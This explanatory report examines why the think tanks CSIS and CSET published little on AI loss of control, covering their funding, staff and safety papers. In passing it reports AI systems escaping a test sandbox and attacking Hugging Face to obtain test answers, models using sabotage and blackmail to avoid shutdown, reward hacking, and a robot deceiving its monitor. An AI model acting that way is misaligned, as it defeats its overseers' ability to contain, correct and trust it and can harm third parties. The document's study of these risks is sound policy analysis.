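# Why CSIS and CSET wrote little about loss of control of AI

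## What are CSIS and CSET, and what does "loss of control" mean?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are think tanks in Washington, D.C., that write for policymakers. Both treat artificial intelligence largely as a national security issue, and officials and journalists came to know them for their work on computer chips, technical talent and China. The two centers wrote far less about loss of control, the possibility that AI systems will act outside human control in a way that people cannot readily reverse. This is odd in CSET's case, because the philanthropy that paid for its founding was worried about that risk.

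### The two centers

CSIS is older and much larger than CSET. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded it at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. CSIS says it has more than 275 full-time staff, working on defense, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph Dunford took over as chief executive in 2026 from John Hamre, who had held the job since 2000. Individuals, foundations, corporations and government agencies fund its work, according to CSIS's *Financial Information*.

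AI is one of many programs at CSIS, and a recent one. CSIS launched the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on April 3, 2023, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). Its first director, Gregory Allen, had joined CSIS in 2022 from the Pentagon, where he directed strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The program is now called the Wadhwani AI Center, and its director is Aalok Mehta, whose appointment was announced in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). Mehta previously led work on responsible-AI policy at Google. Earlier, he ran domestic policy at OpenAI during the launch of ChatGPT and worked on technology at the White House and in Congress. Allen stayed on as a senior adviser and host of *The AI Policy Podcast* until April 2026, when he announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the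 AI Policy Podcast*.

CSET is still part of Georgetown University, in the Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in early 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown said at the time that the grant would create the largest US center on AI and policy. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had previously run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, writes in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it quickly became "the largest research organization in the world working on AI policy". The field was small, and in a 2025 Fast Company interview, which CSET excerpted, Toner spoke of a "50-person team", less than a fifth the size of CSIS's staff. But CSET has focused mainly on AI from the start. Its research teams cover military applications, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance and the workforce. A data team supports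 them, and a group called Peer Watch tracks how rival countries, especially China, acquire technology.

Toner has led CSET since September 2, 2025, when she succeeded Dewey Murdick as interim executive director. She still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but CSET now lists her as Executive Director. Before joining CSET, she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and then spent a period in Beijing studying Chinese AI.

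### What such a center produces

CSIS and CSET try to inform policymakers but make no policy themselves. A CSET report from September 2025 shows how this usually works. CSET researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to see how Chinese companies and the Chinese military work together. The Wall Street Journal ran the findings as an exclusive. The report then became the centerpiece of a conference where the chairman of the House committee on China gave the keynote, and CSET says it later informed congressional oversight of chip exports.

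Much of the centers' other work is private. Staff at CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* advise officials through private briefings, congressional testimony and published reports, according to the center's page, and CSET's researchers also brief officials. Outsiders cannot count what is said in private briefings, so a tally of publications covers only the public record. That record probably includes most, but not all, of what the centers thought worth saying.

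People also move between the centers and government. Matheny left CSET for the White House, where he held senior posts on technology and national security, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Allen and Mehta moved from government to the centers.

CSIS takes no institutional positions on policy, so a CSIS report gives only the views of the people who signed it. CSIS's *Ethics & Accountability* statement promises them independence and rules out lobbying. CSET's *Funding Policy* similarly bars the center from advocating for policies, but lets its researchers assess which actions would promote security. A gap in either center's publications is therefore weak evidence of what the institution believes, and better evidence of whom it hired, what those people chose to study, and what their readers and funders wanted from them.

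### Loss of control and its neighbors

Specialists have not agreed on a definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found that these differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people could ever regain control.

The second disagreement, which matters more in practice, is over how lasting or harmful the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which might be temporary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Strengthening Emergency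 Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A workable definition between these is that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot *readily* regain it.

"Readily" is a matter of degree, so Stix and colleagues plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people are harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic impact as a stand-in for both. From this they drew three categories. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and stays below the economic threshold at which the US government counts an event as national in scale. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult,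 and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough.

The *Singapore Consensus* includes in loss of control both cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them and cases in which people passively cede control. A ministry might, for example, hand over its decisions to software one at a time until no official remembers how to make them.

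A mild real example came in July 2026. According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment during a test, got onto the internet and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and deflected the attack. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, put three such incidents from that summer at Level 2 on a scale of loss-of-control risk. None of these incidents was a complete loss of control. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, the evidence to date shows that AI systems have some of the abilities needed for one and use them in certain scenarios, but it does not show that any current system could cause one.

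Misalignment, which writers often confuse with loss of control, means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Loss of control concerns the relation between the system and the people around it, so a system can be misaligned while people still control it. In June 2025, HuffPost reported on tests in which advanced models resorted to sabotage and blackmail to keep themselves running, in an article for which CSET records that Toner gave comment. The developers did not intend this behavior, but it happened in a test and nobody lost control of the models.

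Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A single AGI system could do both an accountant's job and a chemist's. CSET's researchers have written about AGI, but often with the concern that China will get it first, which is a separate question from whether anyone could control it. For example, in a 2025 article for The Diplomat that CSET quotes in its annual report, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang argued that Western observers see large statistical models as China's only path to AGI and overlook several others.

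"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In 2026 it includes Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the *Singapore Consensus* singles out for its skill at cyberattack. The model behind the first ChatGPT, from 2022, stopped qualifying long ago.

Compute, finally, is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, supplied by racks of specialized chips in data centers. Jacob Feldgoise, a data analyst at CSET, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that training had taken the larger share of compute, but that the balance would shift toward running models for customers. Compute appeals to policy analysts because chips, unlike a model's goals, are physical objects that researchers can count and governments can stop at the border. The United States set out to stop them with its October 2022 controls on sales to China.

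### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

A think tank that "works on AI risk" could be working on many different problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, but covers it in a separate chapter from everyday unreliability.

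In 2025 Chinese hackers used Anthropic's tools to carry out what CSET calls the first reported AI-orchestrated hacking campaign. This was misuse, because people chose what the AI was used for. The Hugging Face case was different because the models attacked without anyone asking them to, while trying to get a better test score.

An ordinary malfunction can be as simple as a system providing misleading information, an example the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives in its summary of the international report. Nobody wanted the error, but the system is not evading anyone. A user who notices the error can ignore the information, and the developer can try to fix the system.

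It helps to ask whether a person chose the harmful purpose, and whether people can stop or correct the system once they notice. If a person chose the purpose, the case is misuse. If no one did, it is ordinary malfunction when people can still correct the system, and loss of control when they cannot readily do so. The Hugging Face attack is near the border of loss of control, because the models got past the barrier meant to contain them but people stopped the attack.

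The causes of loss of control do not divide neatly, so some cases have to be classified by their outcome. Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", with no misalignment behind it, could set off a loss of control if the system already had enough access and authority. The *Singapore Consensus* allows for people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system, which may end with no human in charge.

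How little the two centers have written about loss of control depends on how broadly the term is defined. In 2021, CSET began a series of papers on AI safety that deals with unintended behavior in machine learning systems, including one on how to measure a system's uncertainty about its own answers. It has also published a brief on the rising costs of AI malfunctions. Counting all of this as work on loss of control would nearly eliminate the gap in the centers' record, but counting none of it would exaggerate the gap, because research on why systems misbehave bears on whether people can control them.

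"Loss of control" also has other meanings. Stix and colleagues found that in defense documents it can refer to an enemy seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, or to a mishap in air combat; in aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path. Searching a security think tank's library for the phrase will therefore turn up many results unrelated to runaway AI.

### The puzzle

CSET had money from a funder that worried about loss of control, and one of its founding staff members had worked for that funder. It was set up to study AI before most of Washington cared about the subject. CSIS had no such founding funder, but the same officials listened to it. Yet through 2023 both centers became known for their work on chips, talent and China, and wrote little about loss of control.

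Four explanations are worth testing. The funder may have intended this, because it wanted a respected security center more than it wanted many papers about loss of control. Government clients may have asked about other subjects; under its funding policy, CSET bases its agenda partly on policymakers' questions. The staff may have studied what they already knew, since many had come from defense, intelligence or China studies. Or the centers' standards of evidence may have kept the subject out, because researchers could count contracts and chips but, until recently, had few loss-of-control incidents to count.

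These explanations can all be partly true, and recent events do not clearly favor one over the others. On August 24, 2026, Mehta moderated a CSIS discussion of AI systems escaping containment, with Toner on the panel. The incidents of that summer had supplied evidence, but they had also put governments under pressure to act. The discussion is therefore consistent with either a lack of evidence or a lack of demand having been the earlier obstacle.

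## How much did the two centers write about loss of control through 2023?

By the end of 2023, CSET had published a small body of work on AI safety. Most of it was about systems that break down or misread their instructions, and little was about systems that people cannot stop. CSIS started later, and its AI director did not include loss of control among the technological threats he described to the Senate in September 2023.

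### How CSET divided its work

By its own count, CSET had published more than 120 reports by August 2021, two and a half years after it opened. CSET (2023) put the total above 250 in an annual report on its first five years.

That annual report divides the center's research into five lines. Applications is about how governments can use AI, Compete about American innovation and tools such as export controls, Workforce about talent, and Peer-Watch about rival countries. The fifth, Assessment, covers safety along with standards, testing, auditing and regulation. CSET's description of Assessment starts from the premise that AI systems are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque". Those are mostly faults of systems that work badly. The description doesn't cover the possibility that a system could work very well and still escape human control.

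CSET counted 165 reports at its third anniversary. Its anniversary brochure has spotlights on immigration, the AI workforce, chip supply chains, cybersecurity, a map of scientific research, and China, but none on safety. The brochure does mention safety in its press section, which lists a magazine interview with Helen Toner about AI failures, and in its plans for 2022, which include more work on when AI systems fail and how to test them.

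A sample of 49 entries from CSET's online publication list, 19 from early 2021 and 30 from the second half of 2023, gives a rough measure of the full list. An entry counts as safety work if its title or summary is about AI systems failing, causing unintended harm, or posing risks because they are so capable. It counts as work on loss of control if its title or summary mentions systems that people may be unable to direct or stop.

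| Period | Entries | Translations of Chinese documents | Safety | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2021 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| March–April 2021 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| August–November 2023 | 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The safety entries are an explainer on how to collect reports of AI incidents, a workshop report on the most advanced AI systems, and a primer on interpretability, which CSET listed among papers on talent and China. The other entries range widely. CSET published on India's AI potential and on military logistics with allies in spring 2021, and on antimicrobial resistance and on AI in climate research in November 2023.

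The sample is small and comes from only two periods, and a report can have a chapter on safety that its title doesn't mention. The sample also missed at least one relevant report, a November 2023 paper on AI standards that CSET filed under "AI safety". But at least eleven CSET publications from 2019 to 2023 dealt with AI safety in a broad sense, starting with a December 2019 paper by Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania on AI safety among the great powers. That is a little over 4 percent of more than 250 reports, which is similar to the 6 percent in the sample.

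Safety papers made up one in twenty of CSET's publications, and papers on chips did not make up much more. At the three-year mark, CSET counted "more than 10" analyses of chip supply chains, and by then it had published at least six papers on safety. CSET became known for its work on chips, but that work was also a small part of its output. If people remember the chip papers and not the safety papers, it is probably because of what officials did with them rather than how many there were.

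### *AI Accidents*

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), published in July 2021, came closest of the safety papers to addressing loss of control. Arnold and Toner argued that policymakers should worry about unintended disasters as well as deliberate misuse. Zachary Arnold was a research fellow at CSET, and Toner was its director of strategy.

They sorted AI failures into three types:

- **Robustness:** unfamiliar or abnormal inputs make the system malfunction.
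- **Specification:** the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted.
- **Assurance:** people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

Arnold and Toner took this scheme from the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and they thank its members by name. So CSET's basic vocabulary came from people who work on AI alignment. The scheme's definition of assurance is close to a definition of loss of control.

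The brief's best-known type of danger, though, is fragility, and its most alarming scenario is a robustness failure. It imagines that US Strategic Command has a new missile defense system, Global Eye, which can launch interceptors on its own because seconds matter. Global Eye mistakes a glare on the horizon, caused by odd atmospheric conditions over the Bering Strait, for a series of missile launches and fires its interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up, and Chinese commanders, thinking they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner based the scenario partly on a real case in which a computer nearly started a nuclear war and a man stopped it, but in their version no one has time to intervene.

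Global Eye causes harm as great as almost anything in the literature on loss of control, but it does so by working as designed after misinterpreting what is in the sky, not by evading anyone. Better testing or a rule that a person must approve each launch might have prevented the disaster.

The specification scenarios come closer to misalignment. In one, a chip company installs software called Optimizr and tells it to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line. Optimizr overheats the factory's six lithography machines, each worth more than $100 million. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts up and never has an outage, but the company goes bankrupt.

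Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system meets its goal as written but not as intended. Optimizr is fictional, but Arnold and Toner also report real cases from laboratories. In a video game, a boat learned to set itself on fire to earn points. A robot learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it was succeeding at its task. The robot case is more relevant to loss of control, because a person who relies on what a system shows them cannot correct a failure they do not see.

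The part on assurance has one sentence on resistance itself. Arnold and Toner write that an AI system "might even actively resist being controlled", by design or because it learned to do so as a strategy during training.

In the example that follows, faulty wiring confuses an airliner's autopilot on a landing approach to Dallas, and the plane banks hard. The pilots pull back on the control wheel, but a stabilization feature damps sudden inputs, and the plane crashes into a hotel. Arnold and Toner modeled the scenario on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and they note elsewhere in the brief that the 737 MAX does not use machine learning. So the example shows a machine that resists its operators because engineers built it that way. The brief doesn't explain or give an example of the other possibility, a system that *learns* to resist.

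An explanation of why an AI system might resist interruption would have taken only a paragraph. Alignment researchers argue that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and keeps that goal. So training that rewards success could also reward avoiding interruption, even if no one intended it. Without this argument, resistance looks like a design flaw that a careful engineer could remove.

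Still, the airliner scenario fits a broad definition of loss of control, since the pilots try to take back control and fail. In another scenario, which is closer to people passively ceding control, New York hospitals use a system called Routr to decide where ambulances go. On New Year's Eve, Routr starts sending all the ambulances to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because Routr's strange decisions have always turned out well before.

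Both disasters end within hours. Neither system copies itself, hides or gains power, and people can switch it off afterwards. Arnold and Toner wrote only about technology that existed or probably soon would, which in 2021 ruled out anything like AGI.

Their recommendations follow from that limit. They wanted the government to collect reports of accidents and near misses, pay for safety research, build a national testbed where developers could stress-test AI systems, and work with other countries, perhaps including China. They wrote that government and industry were spending billions on AI research and almost none of it on safety. More safety research would probably have helped against loss of control too, but they proposed no containment method or emergency plan for a system that resists its operators.

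### The *Key Concepts* primers

Alongside *AI Accidents*, CSET published a series of primers for policymakers called *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Four came out in 2021 and a fifth, on uncertainty, followed later. In the first primer, CSET explains that the subject matters because engineers can show that an aircraft is extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can yet show this for a machine learning system. The primer limits "AI safety" to technical ways of making systems safe and reliable, and leaves out questions such as how to train the people who operate them.

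Two of the primers have little to do with a system's goals. The robustness primer is about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to fool a system. A few small stickers on a stop sign, for instance, can make computer vision software ignore the sign. The interpretability primer is about finding out why a system behaves as it does. That would help people catch a system with the wrong goals, but it would be just as useful for diagnosing a faulty cancer detector.

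The fourth primer, on specification, is the closest to alignment. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) explain why it is hard to tell a machine what you want. Training adjusts a model to improve a number called the objective function, which may be an error rate to lower or a reward to raise. Designers can seldom express everything they want as a number, so they use a proxy.

Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications that can differ. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, for example a robot that moves a mug across a table quickly without breaking anything. The *design specification* is a proxy for this, perhaps a formula that penalizes the robot for moving slowly, coming close to other objects, or putting the mug in the wrong place. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does when running. A system is well aligned when the revealed specification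 matches the ideal one.

Their first examples of failure come from the laboratory, such as a program that learned to win at tic-tac-toe by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Engineers usually catch such tricks early, so Rudner and Toner think policymakers should worry more about errors that testing does not expose. Amazon, for example, built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool learned to copy the gender imbalance in Amazon's hiring, and the engineers found out after several months that it was marking down résumés that contained the word "women's".

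The primer then covers three remedies. A system can learn by imitating people, which works only for things people can do themselves. It can also learn from human feedback. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose which of two videos of a simulated robot looked more like a backflip, and after hundreds of choices the robot could do one. The third remedy is inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants and stays uncertain about the rest. Systems built this way showed more "correction-seeking behavior".

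This is the closest the primer comes to discussing loss of control. If uncertainty about its goal makes a system seek correction, a system that is certain of its goal may have a reason to avoid correction. Rudner and Toner do not draw this inference. They present uncertainty as a cure for overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, and never discuss a system that resists being corrected or switched off.

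Rudner and Toner expected specification problems to grow. Most machine learning systems in 2021 did narrow jobs, such as detecting credit card fraud, and they thought these problems were unlikely to do major harm there. They wrote that the problems would "begin to bite" in more complex settings, and that until research improved, machine learning would suit only "narrow, tightly prescribed settings". Companies released broader systems without waiting for that research, including ChatGPT, which came out about a year later and which people use for almost anything.

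In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's database of scientific papers to see how AI safety research was progressing. They looked at robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behavior or feedback. They did not treat keeping a capable system under control as a separate area. They found eight clusters of papers with a significant amount of research in the three areas.

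Toner co-wrote *AI Accidents*, the specification primer and the 2022 study of the field. That is a lot of the safety work for one person at a center of more than 50 people.

### From fragile systems to powerful ones

*AI Accidents* had dealt with AI that was less capable than its users believed, but in 2023 CSET began to turn its attention to AI that might soon be much more capable. It held a workshop with Google DeepMind in July on the risks of frontier AI, and others in August with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, on where general-purpose AI might go next. The report on the July workshop, *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, came out in October with Toner as lead author. In its summary, CSET describes the risks of the most advanced systems as novel and probably significant, and asks how policymakers can anticipate them.

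CSET also paid for outside research on the problem, which a count of its own reports leaves out. Its Foundational Research Grants program funded research on how to make sure that increasingly general-purpose AI systems "operate as intended", which is close to a definition of alignment. The program also funded work on how outsiders could examine AI systems that companies keep private.

### Gregory Allen's testimony

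The Wadhwani center at CSIS was less than nine months old at the end of 2023, so its record is short. Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023 is a good guide to its priorities. The hearing was about threats to national security from advanced technology, so Allen could choose which threats to raise.

In *Advanced Technology*, Allen (2023) based the case on falling costs. He told the senators that companies, small groups and even individuals can now do things that once took a government, and he gave three examples.

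- **Drones:** During the battle for Mosul in 2016, Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in a month, about 100 of them to deliver explosives. A typical drone cost around $650.
- **Pathogens:** The American biological weapons program of the Second World War employed roughly 4,000 people. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the same steps with a handful of experts, although its biological attacks failed. Gene editing has since made the work easier.
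- **Forged media:** Criminals have used fake recordings of chief executives to steal millions of dollars, and in 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president surrendering to Russia.

In every case, someone intends the harm and technology makes it easier to inflict. AI is not central to most of these cases, and only the forged media depend on it throughout. The passage on pathogens does not mention AI, and Allen notes that the drones in Ukraine were mostly under remote human control.

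Allen acknowledges, in half a sentence, that AI can cause "unintentional harm through technical or managerial failures". The technical failures he then describes are ordinary malfunctions. Language models hallucinate, or make things up, and are unreliable in other ways, which he says makes customers reluctant to use them where safety is at stake. The testimony contains nothing about systems that pursue their own goals or that people cannot stop.

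Yet Allen proposed a stronger remedy than Arnold and Toner had. He called for the government to license the most advanced AI models and to require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who develop or use such models on their computers. He argued that existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must still obey lending law, but no single regulator covers a model that can discuss medicine, engineering and military strategy.

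A licensing office could also refuse a model that its developer could not control, so the policy Allen proposed would have been useful against loss of control. But he did not make that argument or say what a developer would have to prove to get a license.

The proposal takes up one sentence. Allen gave far more space to export controls, and he called for another $44.6 million a year for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them, including 48 new positions. He cites four of his own CSIS publications in the testimony, two about the war in Ukraine and two about the chip contest with China.

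### How far "engaged little" is accurate

CSET engaged little with loss of control, but it engaged more with AI safety in general. By the end of 2021 it had explained reward hacking and misspecified goals to policymakers in plain language, which few others in Washington were doing. *AI Accidents* has one sentence and a couple of scenarios about systems that resist control, and the specification primer comes close to the subject but doesn't discuss it. CSET's 2023 workshops came closer, though its summaries of them discuss risk in general terms.

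The phrase is accurate on both counts for CSIS, but there is less evidence. It comes from a young program and one hearing, with three months of 2023 still to come. Allen may have had views on loss of control that he saw no reason to raise with that subcommittee.

Allen's testimony could have come from someone who had never thought about loss of control. But Toner and her co-authors knew the alignment literature, cited it in their CSET papers, and used its categories, so ignorance cannot explain why CSET wrote so little about loss of control.

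## Why did a funder worried about AI risk pay for a security think tank?

CSET's founding funder, Open Philanthropy, did not publicly ask it to write about loss of control. The funder followed effective altruism, an approach to charity that chooses causes by how much good each dollar is likely to do. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown $55 million over five years to launch CSET and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, it had by then given a little over $110 million to the cause, so CSET accounted for about half.

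The funder, Open Philanthropy, explained its reasons on a public grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It wrote that officials in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority. Having better technology than any rival does not prevent accidents or "emergent effects", which come from the way the parts of a system interact and can't be found by inspecting any one part. Open Philanthropy's examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks early because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It thought that some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or emergent effects, and that single-mindedly pursuing superiority could make them much worse.

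If that is right, the funder needed to reach the people pursuing superiority in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. They would probably not have listened to a group of AI safety researchers, but they might have listened to a security center led by the former head of IARPA.

### *Technology Roulette*

The argument about superiority came from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security. Its subtitle begins "Managing Loss of Control". An August 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy allowed Danzig to produce the report, and another grant of $400,352 in September 2018 paid for outreach, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*. So when Open Philanthropy cited Danzig to justify CSET, it was citing research it had financed. A footnote on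 the CSET grant page discloses the outreach grant but not the earlier one.

Danzig argued that militaries want superiority mainly because it deters attack. Deterrence can stop an enemy who is deciding whether to strike, but it has no effect on a software error. New technology also spreads quickly, often to countries with lower safety standards and budgets. More militaries then run complex, interacting systems that they only partly understand. Danzig concluded, in work published by CNAS, that progress toward superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control. He thought nobody could reliably estimate that risk, and he saw no way to eliminate it. He compared the situation to loading more and more bullets into more and more revolvers held to humanity's head, any of which could go off by accident.

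The usual answer is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve any use of force. Danzig thought this helped little, and less over time, because, as he discussed in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), commanders now see most of a battle on screens, after computers have collected and combined the data. A commander who approves a strike is therefore relying on the machine that proposed it. The article gives an example from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile, its operator did not override it in time, and both of the jet's crew members died.

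Danzig's example of emergent effects was the start of the First World War. Railways, telegraphs and mass mobilization let each power deploy a huge army quickly, which put pressure on all of them to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The railways and telegraphs worked, but together they left leaders with almost no choice.

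Danzig used "loss of control" to cover accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, a much broader meaning than AI systems acting in ways people cannot readily stop. He counted the Patriot case as loss of control, although soldiers could take the system off automatic mode and later did. He recognized that AI differs from a nuclear weapon, which cannot think, copy itself or rewrite its own controls. But he treated a military AI turning hostile as an extreme case and thought simple error far more likely.

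CSET's safety work closely resembles this. In Danzig's terms, the Global Eye scenario in *AI Accidents*, in which a false alarm ends in a retaliatory strike, is an accident followed by an emergent effect. Someone persuaded by *Technology Roulette* would want officials to hear many stories like that one, but wouldn't necessarily want a paper on AI systems that resist being switched off.

Danzig recommended planning for accidents, designing systems that fail safely, and working with opponents on shared controls, accident reporting and treaties. People at CSIS could also have heard these recommendations, because CNAS listed James Cartwright, a retired Marine general who held a chair at CSIS, among the speakers at the report's launch in June 2018.

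### The plan for CSET

The goals on the 2019 grant page are narrower than the reasoning above them. CSET planned to:

- assess technology around the world, especially in countries that interest US policymakers;
- write reports and briefings for those policymakers, with practical options;
- train staff, students and others for important policy jobs.

Alignment research is not among these goals, and neither is reducing accidents or arms races.

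Part of the reason is that Open Philanthropy paid for alignment research separately. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the CSET grant and ran the funder's work on AI governance. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), he put technical alignment work in one group of grants and work on policies, laws and institutions in another. CSET was in the second group, as a source of advice on issues such as "great power technology competition".

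Muehlhauser also explained that the funder had no list of policies for CSET to promote because it often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might increase it by favoring countries with lower safety standards. His example of a simple bet was a grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing, which is worth 40 units on average. If 40 of those 60 percentage points were instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would be zero. A funder in that position has good reason to pay for well-informed advisers, who can choose a policy once more is known.

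According to Inside Philanthropy, the center was Matheny's idea. Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI. When CSET opened, Matheny laid out three streams of research in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*: scientific and industrial competitiveness, the movement of talent and knowledge, and the effects of AI on other strategic technologies. The last stream included how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation. Matheny said people should worry about AI systems being brittle rather than powerful. He said such primitive systems would lead to "digital Flubber", a reference to the bouncing goo in a Disney comedy, rather than to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

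CSET followed this plan. In July 2019, Toner told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that Open Philanthropy also funded, that "so far we've been focused on this US-China competition angle" (Wiblin and Harris 2019, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*). She hoped to look later at the wider changes AI might bring.

Work on competition could still serve Danzig's purpose. CSET's work on China had just given Toner the chance to testify to a commission that Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. She told Wiblin and Harris that she had urged its members not to think of AI as a widget they could lock inside US borders. Researchers share most advances openly, she argued, so heavy restrictions would mostly drive the best researchers abroad. She also thought it was premature to put AI weapons at the center of the discussion.

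But CSET could meet all of its goals without making any official more worried about accidents. Open Philanthropy relied on the staff to raise that concern. It praised the founding team, most of whom came from government, intelligence or security studies, as able to give "safety-conscious advice", but set no target for how much of the advice should be about safety.

### What the funder feared

Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could go wrong. One was that it might be too early, because the risks of advanced AI were "speculative and poorly understood" and CSET might therefore have nothing useful to tell policymakers.

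Open Philanthropy also worried that a center on AI and security could attract so much attention that governments would regulate AI too early and do harm. It expected CSET to be cautious and "communicate carefully". Publishing many papers in 2019 on machines escaping human control would have risked prompting such regulation. CSET staff reviewed the grant page before it went online, so they knew that their main funder preferred caution, though this doesn't show that Open Philanthropy told them to keep quiet.

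Open Philanthropy had checked Matheny's reputation with leaders in defense, intelligence and policy, and thought he combined government experience with unusual attention to the risks of new technology. He also shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and had worked for years in global health.

Danzig's report reproduced a checklist that Matheny used at IARPA before starting a research program, and Breaking Defense reprinted it. Staff had to estimate how long a rival nation would need to turn the technology into a weapon. They also had to say whether they would regret inventing it if someone stole it, and whether they could develop defenses first. The questions are mostly about theft and misuse, but staff also had to consider consequences that technological superiority would not prevent. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET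 if Matheny left.

### The money after Matheny

Matheny left about two years later. CSET announced on March 8, 2021 that he was joining the White House, as Nextgov reported in *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, became interim director.

That August, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.92 million over three years, or about $13 million a year. The founding grant provided $11 million a year and still had more than two years to run. If Open Philanthropy did reconsider its support, it decided to increase it, though its brief announcement does not mention Matheny or a review.

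Open Philanthropy also gave CSET two smaller grants. The first was $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still director. The second was $3.33 million over three years to study dual-use research in biology, meaning research that could help people make either medicines or weapons. It came after the August 2021 award, according to Open Philanthropy's undated page for the grant.

| Awarded | Amount | Purpose | Filed under |
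|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | Launch of CSET | AI risk |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support | AI risk |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support | AI risk |
| August 2021 or later | $3.33 million | Study of dual-use biology | Biosecurity |

The $42 million increase that CSET announced in 2021 was probably the August grant and the biology grant combined, which come to $42.25 million. No single grant matches the increase, and CSET wrote that the funder had completed "agreements", in the plural. All four grants add up to $105.25 million, which fits CSET's statement that its total funding from 2019 to 2025 would exceed $100 million.

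Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and the new one was a "validation" of CSET's work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but by the time of the new grant, Open Philanthropy could see that few of CSET's reports were about safety.

### Influence or misjudgment?

One could argue that Open Philanthropy misjudged what a security think tank would choose to study. It wanted policymakers to worry less about superiority and more about accidents, but the center it funded became known for its work on China and chips.

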